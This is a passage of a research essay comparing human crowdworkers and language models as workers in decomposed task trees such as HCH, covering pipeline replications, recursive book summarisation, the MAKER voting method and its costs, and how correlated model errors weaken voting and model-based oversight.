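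Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues dealt with these problems by writing ordinary code, which can confirm that a phrase occurs in the text, that a replacement is shorter and that the quotations are unchanged. Where they couldn't write such a program, they broke "is this good?" into narrower questions and gave the model as little surrounding text as possible. In some of the other studies they reviewed, a model became more accurate when it checked its own answers, while in others it tended to stand by its wrong ones.

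So part of the rebuilt pipelines' reliability came from code rather than from people or models. That limits what we can learn from them about HCH, which is meant to answer questions that nobody can check with a few lines of code. Judging whether a change of wording changes the meaning is much closer to the judgments that HCH would depend on, and the crowd apparently did this better than the models.

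### Instructions that work on one worker and not the other

*LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes how twenty students in a course at Carnegie Mellon University rebuilt crowd pipelines with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Each student chose one of seven pipelines and wrote prompts for its steps. Each student also wrote one prompt for the whole job and compared its results with the pipeline's on at least three test cases.

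The published results list 19 rebuilt pipelines. Classmates rated 16 as correct replications, and the students judged that 10 of the 19 did better than the single prompt. The students picked the test cases and the criteria and marked their own work, so these measurements are weak. Each of the seven kinds of pipeline had at least one version that was both correct and better than the single prompt, which is enough to show that a model was able to run all seven, but not how often such a pipeline helps.

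According to Wu and colleagues, people are better than models at balancing several requirements without being told which comes first. When one student asked the model to find every kind of writing problem in a text, it concentrated on spelling and missed the wordy passages that the pipeline was supposed to shorten. Another student found that when the model had to make a joke sarcastic, the joke stopped being funny. The model also tended to use everything in an untidy set of notes, whereas human workers will usually leave out the parts that don't fit.

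Models responded better to instructions that drew comparisons. In one pipeline, workers see earlier ideas and add new ones, and people tend to stay close to the examples. Students got the model to move away from them by asking for something different, or by calling the earlier ideas low quality and telling it to avoid their faults. Wu and colleagues think such a simple instruction is unlikely to work on crowdworkers, although the students didn't try it on any.

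That finding conflicts with the Mechanical Novel result, where a list of banned suggestions seemed to make things worse. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspected that their prompt was too long and asked for two things at once. The tasks and models were also different. It is therefore safer to conclude that the same words can affect people and models differently than that models in general are easier to move away from an example. An experimenter who gives both the same instructions may be giving them different tasks.

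Some of the instructions that people follow are built into the interface rather than written down. A Soylent worker marks a phrase with the mouse, so the phrase is always in the text. A model that types out the phrase can get it wrong, and one student had to add a sentence to the prompt saying that the segments must be present in the text. If a model fails at a step where people succeeded, the people may have succeeded because the interface prevented the error.

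Students' beliefs about models also shaped the pipelines. Of the three who rebuilt find, fix and verify, two removed the original verify step. One said that models don't have the variable effort and errors of human workers. But the same prompt can give different answers on different runs, and a vote among several runs can filter out some of the bad ones. The students knew this from the course but seem to have forgotten it when they designed their chains.

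### When the workers do the dividing

Of the seven pipelines, price-divide-solve looks much more like HCH than the others. A worker puts a price on a task, and if the price is too high, a worker splits the task into simpler ones. This continues until every piece is cheap enough for someone to do. The workers write the subtasks, so no designer has to understand the problem beforehand.

The crowd version, Turkomatic, had problems that the fixed pipelines avoid. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that workers sometimes wrote poor subtasks and unclear instructions, which led to errors in later steps and to endless loops. Commenters on Christiano's original post had worried about such loops in theory, and they occurred in practice with paid strangers.

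Only one student rebuilt this pipeline with a model. The result beat the single prompt on the student's own test, but it failed when combining the branches' answers. In an essay about a university, one branch said the mascot was a Scot and another said it was an owl, and the final text included both. A person would probably have noticed the contradiction and asked about it, or at least dropped one of the mascots. One student's essays are limited evidence, but they fit what Wu and colleagues saw in other pipelines, where the model kept weak or conflicting material unless a separate step removed it.

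In both cases the individual pieces were done well enough, and the trouble came from splitting the task or combining the results. A study of a fixed pipeline can miss both problems, because the designer has already split the task and can add a cleanup step before the results are combined. Such a study also hardly touches on the earlier worry from the wedding example, that a top node can lose information when it writes a subquestion.

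### Summarising a book without reading it

OpenAI built a far larger tree with both human and model workers. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, or about four pages, so each book had to be divided.

A simple program cut each book into roughly 200 passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, which left about 20 summaries for the whole book. Two more rounds usually reduced these to one. Each call also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to give the model some context from earlier in the book.

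People trained the model one node at a time. For some nodes, a hired labeller read the input and wrote a summary, which the model learned to imitate. For others, the labeller compared two of the model's summaries and chose the better one. The team trained a second model to predict these choices, then used its predictions as a reward for the first. Labellers did not have to read a novel to give this feedback. The OpenAI team describes the method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition and training that begins at the bottom of the tree.

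Working on single nodes instead of whole books saved labellers a lot of time. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single node took. In the time needed to give 100,000 pieces of feedback on nodes, the labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

But the time saved was on each piece of training data, and a tree of people would still take longer than one person to summarise a whole book. Labellers took about two and a half minutes to read a passage and four to summarise it, so 200 passages would take almost 22 hours, before combining the summaries. One person could read the entire book and write the summary in 13 hours. The team ruled out using people to fill in the trees because the cost would be prohibitive. Dividing the job also made it slower for people in Ought's experiments. It saves people time here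 because they do only a sample of the nodes and the model does the rest.

### How errors built up towards the root

By today's standards, the summaries were poor. The team tested its models on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in the training data. People who had read the books gave slightly over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and over 15% a score of 5. On average, the summaries were clearly worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events. In its summary of Barack Obama's memoir, one version of the model introduced someone called Laura, wrote that she had aggressive breast cancer, and moved on to American policy in the Middle East.

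The pattern of errors now matters more than the scores. Labellers rated the whole-book summaries well below the summaries at any single level of the tree, because a mistake near the bottom can pass through every later summary. In a tree with four rounds of summarising, an important detail reaches the final summary only if it is kept in every round.

The model made some errors because it lacked context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a marriage proposal, although the rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking her to dance. This is the same kind of mistake as the one about Ought's "high-school activists", and a careful person who saw only that passage could make it too. The summaries also lost information that was spread thinly across a book. A resentment that builds through small details in every chapter may never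 be important enough to appear in any one summary, even if it is what the book is about.

Labellers also judged each summary only against the text that the node had received, so they had no reason to mark a summary down for repeating a mistake already in that text. The OpenAI team considered letting labellers check the book when something looked odd, and thought this might have reduced the build-up of errors, but the models of the time couldn't take in enough text to do the same.

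Human labellers agreed with each other less often when they worked from less coherent summaries. The quality of these summaries fell towards the top of the tree, so the labellers' judgments became less reliable where mistakes mattered most. Any overseer who relies on summaries from below will find the job harder when those summaries are confused, whether GPT-3 or a person wrote them.

The comparison between people and the model at a single node was less fair than it looks, because for much of the project labellers worked through neighbouring passages one after another and remembered parts of the story that the model never received. The team later counted this among its mistakes. A person could also have avoided the problem with the dance, because the guidelines asked labellers to mark a doubtful reading with a word such as "[maybe]". Nobody ran the same tree with people at every node, so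 we don't know how much of the error at the top came from GPT-3 and how much any worker would have produced from the same fragments.

### Newer models and a less human crowd

Several of the changes designers made for models only worked around limits on input length. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cut Soylent's texts into blocks of ten sentences, reduced Mechanical Novel from six scenes to four, and gave the model a summary of the story instead of the story itself. One of the resulting stories confusingly used "she" for two different characters. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they now handle long material more easily than human workers do.

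The newer comparisons here are of single tasks, so it is harder to say what has happened to the differences in variety, self-checking and response to instructions. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) compared GPT-4 with a well-run crowd of 415 people, who labelled 3,177 pieces of text from scientific papers. The crowd gave 40 labels per piece, which the researchers combined in eight ways. Their best result, 87.5% accuracy, came from adding GPT-4's labels to the crowd's. This would make sense if people and the model tend to mislabel different pieces, and it suggests that a mixed tree could do better than one with a single kind of worker.

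Another study shows that a model can score higher than people and still imitate them poorly. Ferrazzo (2025), in *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?*, used GPT-4o-mini to repeat an experiment in which 34 Spanish-English bilinguals chose a Spanish article, *el* or *la*, to go before an English noun. For one group of feminine nouns, such as "movie" (*película*), people matched the gender of the Spanish word 55% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 88% of the time. Ferrazzo describes this as the model outperforming people. But the original experiment was meant to find out what bilingual people do, and for that purpose the model was off by 33 percentage points. A node of HCH is supposed to answer as one particular human would, so the same gap would count against it.

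The model took 72 seconds for each simulated participant, compared with roughly 25 minutes for a real one. That speed has also affected the human side of these comparisons, because crowdworkers can use the models too. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, used a trained classifier to look for machine-written text, and concluded that models were already producing a large share of the workers' submissions. A node in HCH also has to supply short written answers, so an experimenter who recruits live human nodes online today may be paying people for answers written by language models.

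## A million model calls without an error: cost and voting

Models are also fast and cheap enough for experiments that would be far too large to run with people. In November 2025, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin got a small language model to carry out 1,048,575 steps in a row without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, MAKER, which is a chain like Ought's relay. Every large tree needs some way to get a reliable result from workers who sometimes make mistakes, and MAKER lets us estimate what one such way would cost with models and with people.

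The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Earlier in 2025, leading models that tried to write out a whole solution usually managed five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate dropped to zero. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will make about a thousand mistakes in the 20-disk puzzle, and a single mistake counts as failure.

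### One move per call

MAKER has three parts, and the first is to give each call exactly one move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy has two cases:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

Suppose there are four disks, and the first move has put disk 1, the smallest, on the middle peg. The second case now applies, and the only legal move that leaves disk 1 in place is to put disk 2 on the empty third peg. On the next call, the first case applies, so disk 1 goes clockwise onto disk 2. The model returns its move and the new position, and a program copies both into the next prompt. Nothing else passes between calls, so the model never has to read a growing pile of notes like the one that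 slowed down Ought's relay.

The program also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and calls the model again. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. This gave it three legal moves when the strategy implied there should be only one, and it repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

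Long replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But it did reduce the number of steps on which the first two replies were both wrong, which had been higher than independent errors would produce. I don't expect this filter to work as well on people, since a person's long answer may only mean that they were thorough.

### Voting until one answer leads by k

The remaining part of MAKER is a vote on each move. MAKER requests the same move several times, counts identical replies, and stops when one reply has k more votes than any other. In the million-step run k was 3, so a step ended after three replies if they all matched. Otherwise, voting continued until one reply led by three.

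To see how much this helps, suppose that each call gives the right move with probability p, independently of the others, and otherwise gives one particular wrong move. Suppose also that k = 2 and the votes come in as right, wrong, right, right. The right move wins by three votes to one, and the probability of this sequence is p³(1 − p). Swapping every vote gives wrong, right, wrong, wrong, so the wrong move wins, and the probability is (1 − p)³p. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))² times as likely as the second.

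Every sequence that ends in a win for the right move has a mirror image like this. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the factor is always (p/(1 − p))^k. Those are the odds that the vote picks the right move, and as a probability they come to

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.9, the odds that a single vote is correct are 9 to 1. A lead of two votes raises the odds to 81 to 1, and a lead of three raises them to 729 to 1.

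If p is exactly 0.5, the vote is right half the time for every k, and below 0.5 extra votes make the result worse. With p = 0.4 and k = 3, the vote is right 23% of the time. The threshold is the same as for a simple majority vote, and it is again lower when the wrong votes are spread over several answers. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the smallest models that Meyerson and colleagues tried, got every test step wrong, so voting can't correct its errors.

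The threshold applies to each step separately, so a high average accuracy is not enough. If there is a single step, out of a million, that workers usually get wrong, the run will almost certainly fail when k is large.

Voting also needs workers whose replies vary. Language models choose their words partly at random, which supplies some variation. The copies in ideal HCH would all give the same reply, so a hundred votes would be no more reliable than one.

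### How large k has to be

A perfect run needs every vote to come out right, so its probability is the formula above multiplied by itself once for each step. For a 95% chance of getting through 1,048,575 steps, each vote may fail only about once in 20 million. This means that ((1 − p)/p)^k has to be below roughly 4.9 × 10⁻⁸. Taking logarithms gives

k ≥ 16.83 / ln(p/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.9, ln 9 is 2.197, so k has to be at least 7.66, which rounds up to 8.

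Reaching a lead of k takes more than k calls when the votes are split. On average, each vote moves the lead towards the right answer by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so it takes about k/(2p − 1) votes.

| Per-step success rate (p) | k | Average votes per step | Calls for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.15 million |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.28 million |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
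| 0.6 | 42 | 210 | 220 million |

Workers who are wrong one time in ten need only about three times as many calls as workers who are wrong one time in a thousand. The number of calls rises steeply only when p gets close to 0.5. But rounding k down is risky. With p = 0.999, rounding down to k = 2 reduces the chance of a perfect run to 35%.

Longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. To keep the same overall chance of success, a task with twice as many steps needs half the chance of failure at each step. Each extra vote in the required lead, k, divides that chance of failure by p/(1 − p), so k only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, s. With p = 0.9, a thousand steps need k = 5, a million need 8 and a billion need 11. The total number of calls is therefore proportional to s ln s, which is how Meyerson and colleagues describe the growth in cost.

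That result depends on keeping the pieces small. Suppose each call had to produce 100 moves, and two replies counted as the same vote only if all 100 matched. With p = 0.99 per move, the whole run would cost about twice as much as the one-move version, according to the formula in the MAKER paper. With 1,000 moves per call, it would cost about 17,000 times as much as the one-move version, because almost no reply would get all 1,000 moves right.

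Before the full run, the team tested several models on a sample of steps and estimated what each would cost. In those estimates, Meyerson and colleagues found that a low price per token could be misleading:

| Model | Error rate per step | k | Estimated cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
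| haiku-4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |

gpt-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per token as gpt-4.1-mini, but it makes so many mistakes that using it for the run would cost twelve times as much. The team chose gpt-4.1-mini over the cheaper gpt-oss-20B because OpenAI's service was more dependable for millions of calls. gpt-4.1-mini solved the puzzle at the first k the formula gave. Three votes settled nearly all the steps, though one step took 18.

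### A person in the node

The voting formula applies to people as well as models, provided that their errors are independent, but people would cost far more. Three votes for each of 1,048,575 steps make about 3.15 million calls. If a person needs one minute to read the position and write down the next one, the calls take about 52,400 hours, or 26 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. At ten minutes per call, the length of a turn in Ought's relay, they take 262 person-years. These figures assume that people get 99.9% of the moves right. If people got only 60% right (p = 0.6), the work would take more than 1,800 person-years, even at one minute per call.

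At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the one-minute version costs about $786,000 and the ten-minute version $7.9 million, roughly 225 and 2,250 times the $3,500 estimated for gpt-4.1-mini, which works out to about a ninth of a cent per call. More accurate people wouldn't close the gap, since even someone who never made a mistake, and so needed only one vote per step, would cost $262,000.

Some human judgments are much cheaper than this. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of how well short descriptions capture what individual neurons in a network respond to, puts the price of a task with 15 crowdworker ratings at $0.06, or 0.4 cents per rating. At that rate, 3.15 million answers would cost only about $12,600. But at $15 an hour, 0.4 cents buys about one second of work. A person may be able to rate a picture in a second or two, but can't work out a move with 20 disks that fast.

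Hiring more people would not make the run much faster either. The votes on one step can happen at the same time, but the next step can't begin until somebody has settled the position. At one minute per step, a team working in shifts around the clock would need two years.

Most of this cost comes from the decomposition, because the puzzle itself is easy for a person. Someone moving one real disk per second would finish in about 291 hours, and wouldn't have to read or write out the position at each step because the disks show it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program would solve the puzzle at once, but they chose it as a test of endurance.

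A designer would also divide the task differently for people. In the MAKER formula, a call with 20 moves costs 20 times as much as a call with one. But a person would spend much of the time reading the position, which takes as long for one move as for 20. Suppose reading takes 50 seconds and each move takes ten. Then a person needs 60 seconds per move with one move per call, but only 12.5 seconds per move with 20. With p = 0.999, few people would make a mistake within 20 moves, so the longer pieces would reduce the 26 person-years to between five and six. The best piece size for a model is therefore poor evidence about the best size for a person.

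### What people can still afford to do

These prices rule out putting a live person at every node of a large tree, let alone collecting several votes per node. They also rule out checking long chains of human work by repetition, which is how the model in MAKER achieved its accuracy. Experimenters will have to use small trees or trees of models to infer how a tree of a million human nodes would behave.

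People could still do a small share of the work, as in the designs of OpenAI's book summaries and iterated amplification. None of the toy tasks in iterated amplification needed more than 24,000 decompositions. At ten minutes per decomposition, a person could supply that many in 4,000 hours, or two working years. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more, but argued that learning to split a task should usually take less data than learning to do all of it.

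People could also work only on the steps where models disagree. With gpt-4.1-mini's measured error rate of 0.22%, three independent votes would be split on about 6,900 of the million steps. One person at a minute per step could settle those in 115 hours, for about $1,700. The total would be around $5,000, which a research team could afford. But people would never see a step on which all three votes agreed on the same wrong move. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, that some models get wrong more than half the time. Voting on those steps tends to confirm the mistake.

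### When a mixture costs less than people alone

Someone planning a tree needs to know p, the share of a node's answers that are right. Without an answer key, "right" may mean that a careful person would accept the answer. The obvious way to estimate p is to have people check a random sample of answers. It might be cheaper to have a model check many answers and people check only some of them.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out when the mixture is worth it. Every answer gets a rating G from the model, and a random share also gets a rating H from a person. The estimate starts from the average model rating and adds the average gap between H and G on the answers that have both. This correction removes the model's bias, however large it is. But if the model and the people often disagree, the correction varies a lot from sample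 to sample, and pinning it down takes many human ratings. The mixture is cheaper only if

average of (H − G)² < Var(H) × c_H / (c_H + c_G).

Here c_H and c_G are the prices of a human rating and a model rating, and Var(H) is the variance of the human ratings. When model ratings are nearly free, the last fraction is close to 1. With yes-or-no ratings, the left side is the share of answers on which the human and model ratings disagree, and Var(H) is a(1 − a), where a is the share of answers that people accept.

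Mixing in ratings from a model that disagrees with people on 10% of answers helps if people accept half the answers, because the variance of the human ratings is then 0.25. If people accept 90% of the answers, the variance is only 0.09 and the same model doesn't help. Nearly all the human ratings are then the same, so a modest human sample already gives a precise estimate, and the model's mistakes would only add noise.

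The formula also gives the size of the saving. Suppose a human rating costs 25 cents and a model rating 0.1 cents, people accept half the answers, and the model disagrees with people on 10% of them. The best plan then sends about 5% of answers to people, and reaches any given precision for about 46% of what human ratings alone would cost. Even if the model were free, the cost would still be 40%, because people would have to correct the model's errors. With the model at 0.1 cents, lowering the disagreement to 2% would save far more, bringing the cost down to about 12%.

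Sending people the answers on which the model is most likely to be wrong can help. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on comparisons between two chatbots and reached a fixed precision with about 40% of the usual budget. In that test, however, the expensive rater was a language model, and the cheaper one was a smaller model trained to predict its ratings. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, combining human and model labels again beat using human labels alone, but choosing which answers to send to people was little better than picking them at random. The method depends on the models' estimates of their own uncertainty, which were far from perfect.

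*Beyond Top Activations* combined the two differently, starting with a guess from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, and updating it with crowdworkers' ratings. This produced about the same error as the paper's other methods at a fifth of the cost.

In October 2026, Choi, Kuai and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Their method uses human labels to measure how often a judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then corrects the judge's overall verdict for both. The benchmark's answer key stood in for the human labels. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, only six of the 56 pairs of a judge and a model under test needed fewer human labels than direct checking. On a second benchmark, whose questions include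 images, none did.

A judge can be accurate and still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answers about 80.5% of these questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right just as often. The condition from Angelopoulos and colleagues also suggests that the judge is of little use here, because its error rate of about 0.16 is roughly as large as the variance of 0.157. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, which cut the number of human labels by about a third.

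Choi and colleagues also calculated how expensive a human label has to be before each of the six good pairs saves money. The break-even prices were about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. At $15 an hour, a one-minute check costs 25 cents, and only one pair saves money. A ten-minute check costs $2.50, and four pairs do. Human overseers of difficult work will probably need the longer checks, so mixtures look more attractive for them than for crowdworkers who label simple items. But the harder the work is, the less reason we have to assume that a model judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

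All these methods estimate an average, which is enough to choose k or compare two kinds of node but can't be used to identify which answers are wrong. In a chain like MAKER's, where every step has to be right, the people would still need a way to find the wrong steps.

### A known plan with one right move

Every prompt told MAKER's workers how to solve the puzzle, and the researchers had decided beforehand that each step would be one move. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (finding a plan) from execution (carrying it out) and say that they tested only execution. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes planning and generating ideas as the next step. The Tower of Hanoi run therefore doesn't test the skill that the top node lacked in the wedding example.

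The puzzle suited the method in other ways. The full position fits in a few lines, so no worker lacks context the way Ought's judges did. Each position has exactly one right move under the strategy, and a program can compare two replies character by character. Because the researchers knew the right answers in advance, they could measure p on a sample of steps and set k before paying for the full run. Even choosing k for a question without an answer key would require human judgments like those in the previous section.

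Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at letting the model write the subtasks, using multiplication of large numbers. One call proposes a way to split a problem into two simpler ones and a rule for combining the results. Other calls vote on which of several proposed splits is best. The system then splits the parts again, to a fixed depth of five, and votes on the answers as it combines them. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, much better than it did alone.

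This is much closer to HCH than the million-step run, though multiplication has a well-known method and a product anyone can check. The voting also works differently. Two good ways of splitting the wedding question would rarely use the same words, so if we counted identical replies, they would count as different answers. Voting on a list of proposals avoids that problem, but p then becomes the chance that a worker recognises a good split, which we can't estimate from gpt-4.1-mini's 99.78% score on moving disks.

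## Whether repeated workers make the same mistakes

Repeating a question helps only if the worker's mistakes vary. Suppose Anna and Ben both answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and both get 60% of them right. Anna has a 60% chance of being right each time she sees any question, independently of her earlier answers. Ben always gives the same answer to the same question, so he is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the other 40%.

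If we ask Anna each question 11 times and take the majority answer, her score rises to 75%. With 101 repetitions it reaches about 98%. Ben scores 60% however often we ask. We need to ask the questions a second time to tell them apart, but we don't need an answer key. Ben gives the same answer both times, while Anna does so only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

### Same score, different votes

Most real workers are somewhere between Anna and Ben. To place them, take two answers to each question, mark each one as right or wrong, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of marks. This error correlation is 0 for Anna and 1 for Ben. Two more invented workers, Carla and David, have the same intermediate value:

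| Worker | Chance of being right | Score on one round | Error correlation | Score with very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% on every question | 60% | 0 | 100% |
| Carla | 75% on four-fifths of the questions, 0% on the rest | 60% | 0.375 | 80% |
| David | 90% on half of the questions, 30% on the rest | 60% | 0.375 | 50% |
| Ben | 100% on 60% of the questions, 0% on the rest | 60% | 1 | 60% |

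With enough votes, voting selects the answer that the worker gives most often to each question. Carla's most frequent answer is right on 80% of the questions, so her score approaches 80%. David's is right on only half, so voting lowers his score. A high error correlation therefore suggests that voting will help less than it would if the errors were independent, but it doesn't show whether voting will help at all.

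### Calling one model several times

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, 300 claims to check. Each claim came with evidence, and the model had to choose one of four verdicts. A single call was right on 186 claims, or 62%. The majority verdict from five calls, each with the evidence in a different order, was right on 196.

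A worker like Anna, with a 62% chance of being right on every claim, would have got at least 215 claims right by majority vote. Her five answers would have been unanimous on only about 30 claims, compared with 200 for the model. In an earlier test on 100 claims, the majority of eight calls was right on 48 and a single call on 50. All these calls used the setting that makes a model choose its most likely words, so only the order of the evidence could change the answer. A more random setting might have produced more varied answers.

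Giving the calls different jobs didn't make their mistakes independent either. Pavlíček and colleagues also built a "Tribunal", in which some calls propose evidence for and against a claim and another call audits each quotation without being told what the quotation was meant to prove. In an early version with one model in every role, the Tribunal reached a firm verdict on 50 of 100 new claims. 22 of those verdicts were wrong, and the single-call judge had been wrong on the same 22 claims. In the later study, using an auditor from a different model family did not make the Tribunal's verdicts more independent of the judge's.

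A parent node in a tree often has to check what its children return. If the parent and child are the same model, whatever led the child to a wrong answer may also lead the parent to accept it.

### Different models with the same wrong answers

Using several models instead of one helps less than one might expect, even when the models come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies.

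Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so a measure of shared mistakes has to correct for accuracy. Two models with 90% accuracy whose mistakes are independent would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual share is 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to each option. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

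They also found that model judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%, on a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with a reference answer. Five small open models averaged 66% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92%, with an error correlation of 0.56. These three were all wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

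Errors in the answer key could explain part of that difference. Suppose 5% of the key is wrong and three judges make independent mistakes on 4% of the items. All three will be marked wrong on most of the mislabelled items, so they score about 91%, and their error correlation is 0.51 even though their real mistakes are independent. The same faulty key would add only about 0.01 to the correlation between judges with 63% accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation barely changed when up to 10% of the labels were wrong, but they tested this on the weaker models, where one would expect little effect.

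A faulty answer key is a less convincing explanation for the other comparison, on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The same three frontier models were right 71% of the time on average, with a correlation of 0.60, and about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce those figures. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, less often than the average judge, so together they behaved a little like David.

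### The forecasting comparison

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares how strongly forecasting errors correlate among models and among people. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had since been settled. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models are close to a single oracle with some noise added.

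The comparison is weak. Spiro cites a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues for the human range and did not calculate a human figure on the same questions. The error measure itself also produces a high correlation. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so any two forecasters subtract the same number on every question. Two people who wrote down random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half the questions ended in "yes".

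The three models may well share many mistakes, as Kim's and Goel's results would suggest. But 0.77 is very weak evidence of this, and the gap between 0.77 and 0.1–0.3 doesn't show how much models differ from people.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A common way to express error correlation is to convert a panel into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their effective number is

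n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Averaging n independent answers reduces the variance by a factor of n, while averaging correlated answers reduces it by less. Nine judges with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.39 reduce it only as much as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges would. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/ρ, which is about 2.6.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports those figures for nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, applied the same formula to 21 combinations of model and prompt.

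| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in Kohli, three datasets | 9 | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Models in *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Open models in Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Frontier models in Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Human annotators in Kohli, three datasets | 10 | 0.08–0.16 | 4.0–5.8 |

(The human correlations follow from Kohli's effective votes by running the formula backwards. The ten open judges are five models with two prompts each.)

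The vote of nine models was right on 72% of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If the models' errors had been independent, we would expect the vote to be right about 94% of the time and all nine to be wrong on fewer than one pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Kohli found that the best single model matched or beat the whole panel on every dataset, but in *SynthAVE* the panel beat each of its members. Carla and David show how both results can occur at similar correlations. The studies also differ on whether it helps to choose models from different families. In *SynthAVE* the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, but Kohli's most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude and Gemini, which come from different families. Hossain and colleagues found that models from the same family made more similar errors than models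 from different families on one dataset, and less similar errors on another.

Mixing strong and weak models lowered the correlation between their mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. On the main dataset, however, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. The added independence did not make up for the weak models' lower accuracy.

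The human row looks much better than the rest, but the comparison favours people because Kohli's answer key was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators, and the human votes were sampled from those same annotators' labels. If most annotators misread a sentence, their misreading became the right answer, and the models that read it correctly were all marked wrong together. A large enough sample of the annotators would score almost 100% by definition. The study shows that individual people stray from the human majority in more varied ways than models do, but it can't show how often most people are wrong together.

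### Fifteen models and Colombian law

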